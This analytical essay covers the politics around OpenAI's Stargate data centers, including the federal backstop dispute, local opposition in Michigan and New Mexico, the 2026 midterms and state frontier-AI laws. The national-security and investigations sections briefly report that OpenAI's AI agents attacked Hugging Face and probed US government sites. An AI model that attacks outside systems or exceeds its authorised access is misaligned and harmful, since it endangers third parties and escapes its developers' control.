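Early charges of favoritism often came from people with a stake in the matter. Within a day of the Stargate ceremony, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, questioned whether the partners had the money. House Democrats later asked whether GSA's dealings with xAI were a favor to Musk. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief gave critics a better opportunity to make their case.

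On 5 November Sarah Friar told a Wall Street Journal interviewer that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance AI chips. Under such a guarantee, taxpayers repay the lenders if the borrower cannot, so lenders charge less interest. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly." Later that day she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word "backstop" "muddies the point" (Dataconomy, 2025). *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) also quotes her appeal to patriotism, in which she said that "American strength in technology" requires both the private sector and the government to play their part.

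The next day Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. Within hours, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and that governments "should not pick winners or losers", according to Tom's Hardware (2025). On 7 November unnamed officials told reporters that the idea was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

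Sacks's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the January ceremony, where Trump presented OpenAI and its partners as builders of a national project. Ten months later, Sacks, his adviser, described OpenAI as replaceable. The endorsement evidently did not commit the government to keeping the company in business.

Altman's denial was narrower than it sounded. On 27 October, nine days before Friar's interview, OpenAI had asked the White House science office to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and server production. The same letter urged the administration to offer grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand American manufacturing, including production of the grid components that data centers need. Altman can defend his post as accurate, because a guarantee for an electrical transformer manufacturer is not a guarantee for an OpenAI data center. But the tax credit would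 have gone to data centers, and OpenAI is the customer for many of them.

In a letter to Sacks and Kratsios published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) on 18 November, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, tied OpenAI's requests to the administration's "close ties with AI executives and donors", including millions of dollars given to Trump's White House ballroom. She suspected that OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the state would have to rescue it. She asked officials to tell her by 1 December which subsidies they planned to offer and whom they had met to discuss them.

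Sacks had not replied by 28 January, when Warren (2026) put similar questions to Altman. She compared OpenAI's commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years with its sales forecasts. She calculated that sales of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each year from 2029 to 2033 would total $1.1 trillion, leaving a gap of $300 billion. The calculation is rough because it omits the $90 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2026 and 2027, which would narrow the gap, and salaries and all other costs, which would widen it.

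Some commentators thought fears of a bailout were misplaced. In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) rejected the comparison with banks, arguing that no technology company is too big to fail and that OpenAI was unlikely to need rescuing anyway.

Public outcry over Friar's remark led the administration to rule out a backstop, and few politicians wanted to defend a bailout. Warren's first letter came 11 days later, so it did not cause that decision, though her letters may have made the idea harder to revive. When the Pike County project needed credit support in 2026, Nvidia supplied it. But the federal government leased land for the campus and helped bring in Japanese money for its power plants, and Warren had asked about equivalent subsidies as well as guarantees.

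### Saline Township votes no

Saline Township is a farming community in Michigan with a budget of about $1 million a year. In 2025 the developer Related Digital asked it to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a data center. The planning commission rejected the plan, and the township board voted four to one against it.

Goldman (2026), in *A Michigan farm town voted down plans*, reports that the developer and the landowners sued for "exclusionary zoning" two days after the board's vote. They argued that the township had no industrial land and had therefore unreasonably shut out a legitimate use. The township's lawyer recommended a settlement, and the board signed one within weeks. The settlement gave the township about $14 million for farmland preservation, fire departments and local projects, and set limits on noise, water use and expansion. The developer started building in November.

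Kelly Marion, the only board member who voted for the plan, told Goldman that she did not favor a data center either, but she thought the township could not win. Its insurer would cover only limited legal costs, and if the township kept fighting and lost, homeowners might have owed tens of thousands of dollars in tax assessments.

Trump's endorsement cannot have much influenced the vote or the settlement, because OpenAI and Oracle announced the site as part of Stargate only afterwards. It may have mattered earlier. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the office of Gretchen Whitmer, Michigan's Democratic governor, contacted the company about a Stargate site in the state in February 2025, after the White House announcement. Whitmer and Altman met by video that spring. This is some of the best evidence that the White House announcement raised OpenAI's standing with officials, even in the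 other party, though Whitmer had been trying to attract data center companies since late 2024.

Once construction began, opponents tried nearly every remedy left to them:

- Kathryn Haushalter, who lives across the road from the site, asked to join the lawsuit as a defendant and challenge the settlement. A judge refused in February 2026, partly because she had come too late.
- Another resident began a campaign to recall three board members. By August, Michigan residents who had tried to recall officials over data center votes were struggling to get on the ballot, according to Figueroa Nogueira (2026), in *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights*.
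- Dana Nessel, the state's attorney general, challenged the heavily redacted contracts under which the utility DTE will supply the power. She argues that they do not prove the companies' claim that other customers won't pay more. The companies replied that the project was on schedule, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026).
- Haushalter's lawyer asked the State Tax Commission to deny Oracle a 50% tax break for 12 years. The township reaffirmed the tax break on 11 November 2026, and the commission has yet to decide, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Reaffirms Tax Break for $43 Billion OpenAI, Oracle Data Center*.

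Some people went as far as making threats. The township's treasurer, Jennifer Zink, resigned over them in May 2026, according to 404 Media's *Township Leader Resigns in Tears Over OpenAI Data Center Death Threats*. The township's board had voted against the project.

The critics lost in Saline, but their defeat helped opponents organize elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware, at least 19 Michigan municipalities have since put moratoriums on new data centers, and a regional water authority has refused to serve proposed ones. A moratorium gives a town time, which Saline did not have, to write zoning rules before a developer applies.

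### Project Jupiter waits for power

Critics had more leverage in New Mexico, because Oracle's Project Jupiter campus in Doña Ana County still needs state approval for its power supply. In October 2026, more than 4,000 people were working on the site, and the buildings were nearly complete but had no electricity. The developers want to power them with fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas, but the state has not granted an air quality permit and nobody has built the gas pipeline, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026).

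Opponents of Project Jupiter first went to court in August, when two environmental groups, New Energy Economy and the Center for Biological Diversity, asked the New Mexico Supreme Court to intervene. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, supported both challenges, News From The States reported. The court paused the permit process on 23 August. Less than a month later it unanimously lifted the pause and denied an environmental group's challenge, according to *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (Salas, 2026).

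The permit records hurt the project more than the lawsuits had. In October the state Environment Department released thousands of pages of them, including emails about new modeling its staff had requested. The updated model showed pollutant concentrations twice as high as the developers had reported. On 14 October New Energy Economy asked the hearing officer to dismiss the application. The next day Oracle announced that it would redesign the plant and cut its yearly greenhouse gas emissions by 35%, from about 8.8 million tons to 5.7 million, according to KANW's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026).

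An Oracle vice president, Mahesh Thiagarajan, credited the department's staff, who had "pushed us to address the concerns raised by the public". Companies seldom say so plainly that criticism changed a design. Oracle needed the permit, so it had good reason to flatter the officials deciding on it. But the design did change, and public objections and official questions both contributed.

It also delayed Oracle. The department's lawyers called the revised application "not ready for primetime", and on 3 November the department and the developers jointly asked to cancel the December hearing. A decision will probably slip into 2027, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). By then New Mexico will have a new governor, Deb Haaland, who has promised to pause large data center projects on her first day.

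Oracle appealed to patriotism in its *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026), telling regulators in July that the campus would help the United States "remain at the forefront" of AI. The regulators' staff kept asking about pollution. Opponents had their own argument about China, since Bloom Energy, which makes the fuel cells, depends on China for scandium, one of the metals in them.

One episode in New Mexico comes close to silenced criticism, though the cause was a threat of litigation rather than the patriotic shaming the hypothesis predicts. On 24 September the New Mexico Environmental Law Center and the Tech Initiative published a report on Project Jupiter that covered its lobbying, possible conflicts of interest and the nondisclosure agreements that officials had signed. They took it down within 24 hours, after a lawyer for the developers, Jennifer Bradfute, sent a cease-and-desist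 letter. She said the report contained false statements, some about her and her firm. By mid-November the groups had checked it and put an updated version back online, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026). Oracle responded that organizations suing the project had commissioned the report.

A judge has allowed a lawsuit to proceed against the county's approval of $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds for Project Jupiter, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Judge: Project Jupiter lawsuit to proceed*.

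### The November 2026 elections

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers. In all but one, they backed restrictions or rejected pro-development proposals, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them 'compute campuses'* (Sataua, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents approved a data center (CBS News, *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*).

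Democrats also ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that took a hard line on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Data centers featured in hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of campaign television advertisements, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). OpenAI has sites or commitments in Texas, Ohio, Georgia and New Mexico.

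| State | Where OpenAI is involved | What the next governor promised | What may limit the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Abilene, Shackelford County, Milam County | Gina Hinojosa: no approvals until new laws pass | These sites are already under way |
| New Mexico | Doña Ana County | Deb Haaland: a pause on large data centers from her first day | The buildings are nearly complete, though without power |
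| Ohio | Pike County | Amy Acton: a moratorium until projects use union labor, pay all their utility costs and bring their own energy | The campus plans its own power plants and stands partly on federal land |
| Georgia | Effingham County | Keisha Lance Bottoms: a pause on all new construction | She still has to review existing tax agreements |

The candidates promised pauses rather than bans. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, a newsletter from a company that sells data on these projects, counted nine states whose current or next governor has imposed or promised a pause. In Texas, which has the most Stargate sites, the Republican incumbent, Greg Abbott, had already suspended new permits in August. Less than two years earlier, a Republican president had promised to make building as easy as possible.

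Critics of AI do not deserve all the credit for the result. In *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval*, Doan, Ford and Eckhouse attribute the broader Democratic victory, which also took both houses of Congress, to anger over the cost of living and the war in Iran. The ballot measures are better evidence than the races for governor because voters were deciding only about data centers, though some may have rejected them out of concern for their electricity bills. Residents made data centers an issue through years of organizing, but high prices probably account for many of the votes.

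### Data centers become "compute campuses"

Just before the election, OpenAI confirmed that it wanted to call data centers "compute campuses". Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called public scrutiny "good and healthy" and predicted that AI would dominate the 2028 presidential race, according to Mint's *OpenAI wants to rename data centres as ‘AI compute campuses’*. Two days after the vote, the company published a National Community Compact. Lehane wrote that voters had made their concerns clear and that OpenAI needed "to listen and respond with concrete action".

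Sataua reports that in the compact, OpenAI promises to pay for its own electricity and the grid equipment it needs, publish construction plans, commission independent noise studies and report its water and power use. It also promises not to require officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before talking to the company, a practice that had angered people in New Mexico. OpenAI says it has committed $80 million beyond taxes to Effingham County, Georgia, including free school meals for all 14,000 students there.

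OpenAI promises residents a say in how future sites "it owns and operates" are built, but it rents most of the Stargate sites. Related Digital developed the one at Saline, and SB Energy will own the one in Pike County. Unless OpenAI writes the same promises into its leases, residents near rented sites will have to get them from the landlord.

The name has impressed few outsiders. Allen Adamson, a brand strategist, told Sataua that "you can't rename your way out of a problem" and that a campus suggests a university rather than a warehouse. But the compact is a substantial concession, and its timing makes the cause unusually clear, since Lehane named the election as the reason. OpenAI was offering school meals and noise studies to win the approval of people whom a presidential ceremony had not persuaded.

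### State laws on frontier AI

Critics who wanted rules for the models themselves also did better in the states than in Washington. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, about three months after the Senate dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Later that month Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

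Both governors signed these laws well before the agent incidents of summer 2026, so the incidents cannot explain them. The California act grew out of a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, so Stargate cannot have provoked it either. The act's sponsors succeeded by asking for less, mainly disclosure. Federal opposition did not stop California and New York, but these are the large states where Trump's disapproval does a governor the least political harm.

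### Critics who claim patriotism

Related Digital's spokesperson told Goldman that the Saline project answered "a clear national imperative to keep us competitive". The neighbor who has fought it hardest, Kathryn Haushalter, is a former Marine who bought her farm after returning from Afghanistan. Asked why she persisted, she said that maybe she was stubborn, or "maybe it's because I was a Marine". Her service would make it awkward to call her unpatriotic, and no one involved in the project seems to have done so.

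Conservative critics make a broader claim, that the companies put their own power ahead of the country. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large populist audience, campaigned against the moratorium on state AI laws. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Populists like Bannon see the executives at the White House as an elite that has captured a president whose voters distrust it. Trump's praise does not answer this criticism, because the praise is what they object to.

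Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has similar concerns. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release. The tests would cover risks including loss of control and the use of models as weapons by America's adversaries. The bill presents testing as national defense, which makes it hard to call its supporters friends of China. Congress has not passed the bill.

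Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, is trying to persuade more of his party to support safeguards. Asked about "compute campuses", he told Sataua that residents would still see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that uses water and raises their bills. These local complaints are very different from concerns about losing control of AI, but raising them may be a practical way for a safety group to find Republican allies.

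National security is an argument for caution as well as for competing with China. A frontier developer runs its models on American computers, connects them to American networks and sells them to American agencies. If it loses control of one, Americans are likely to be the first people in danger, and a lead over China is worth little if the developer of the leading system cannot control it. For example, in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company headquartered in New York, and in September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites.

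Supporters of rapid development can reply that an American pause would not stop China from building an uncontrolled model of its own. This is a serious objection to a unilateral pause, but a poor one to testing models before release or securing the computers they run on, because those measures protect the country whatever China does. The incidents strengthened this argument more than any wording could have, because critics could now point to actual events.

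### Employees and investigators

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that treated the US government as a leader rather than an opponent, asking it to lead the effort to slow AI development to a safe pace. This made it harder to accuse the signers of working against their country, since they build the technology and want their own government in charge of it.

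The letter is some evidence that a national project does not quiet uneasy staff. But the industry employs many times more people than signed it, and nobody knows how many others stayed silent because their company's work seemed patriotic or because they feared for their jobs.

The executives soon adopted some of the letter's language. Amodei called his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The employees may have influenced them, but so may the attack on Hugging Face, which came in the same month as the letter, and the dangerous behavior that the companies had seen in tests and outsiders had not. The government did not take the lead as the signers had asked, since Trump's September accord leaves the companies to police themselves.

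Investigators had more power than the signers. Axios reported that Hawley opened a Senate investigation of OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack. The attack plainly prompted this investigation, although Hawley had wanted mandatory testing for a year. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. According to Axios, the FTC inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. If so, the attack did not prompt that inquiry, though it may have made it more consequential.

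These probes are evidence against the idea that endorsement protects companies from regulators, since Hawley belongs to Trump's party and Trump's appointees run the FTC. But neither investigation has produced a penalty or a rule, and the administration can close the FTC's inquiry. Congress may become the greater threat to the companies, because Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and with them the power to issue subpoenas. Warren could then demand answers that she could only request in 2025.

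### Is the endorsement a distraction?

Some critics think that ceremonies and one-dollar contracts distract from larger favors. In November 2025, Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published "You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business" in The Wall Street Journal. Warren cited the article in both of her letters. The amounts support the critics' focus on larger favors, since a 35% tax credit on a $43 billion campus like the one at Saline would be worth about $15 billion if every dollar qualified, while the one-dollar chatbot orders brought their suppliers almost nothing.

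The Michigan case also fits this view, since opponents there lost because of state zoning law and a township's small legal budget. But praise and favors are not always separate. Whitmer's office called OpenAI after the White House announcement, so a critic who ignored the ceremony would miss how the project reached Michigan.

Defenders of the federal deals argue that adoption gives the public more control over AI companies, because customers can set terms that outsiders cannot. GSA officials have defended OneGov with a version of this argument, which is somewhat persuasive.

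The Pentagon has made the most aggressive use of a federal customer's leverage so far, though, and it wanted Anthropic to remove limits rather than add them. Buying gives control to whoever runs the government, and they may want fewer restrictions than the public does. Wheeler asked in 2025 what the public should expect in return for supporting these companies. Saline Township lost but obtained written limits on noise and water. GSA has announced discounts and data protections, but no comparable limits on what the models may do.
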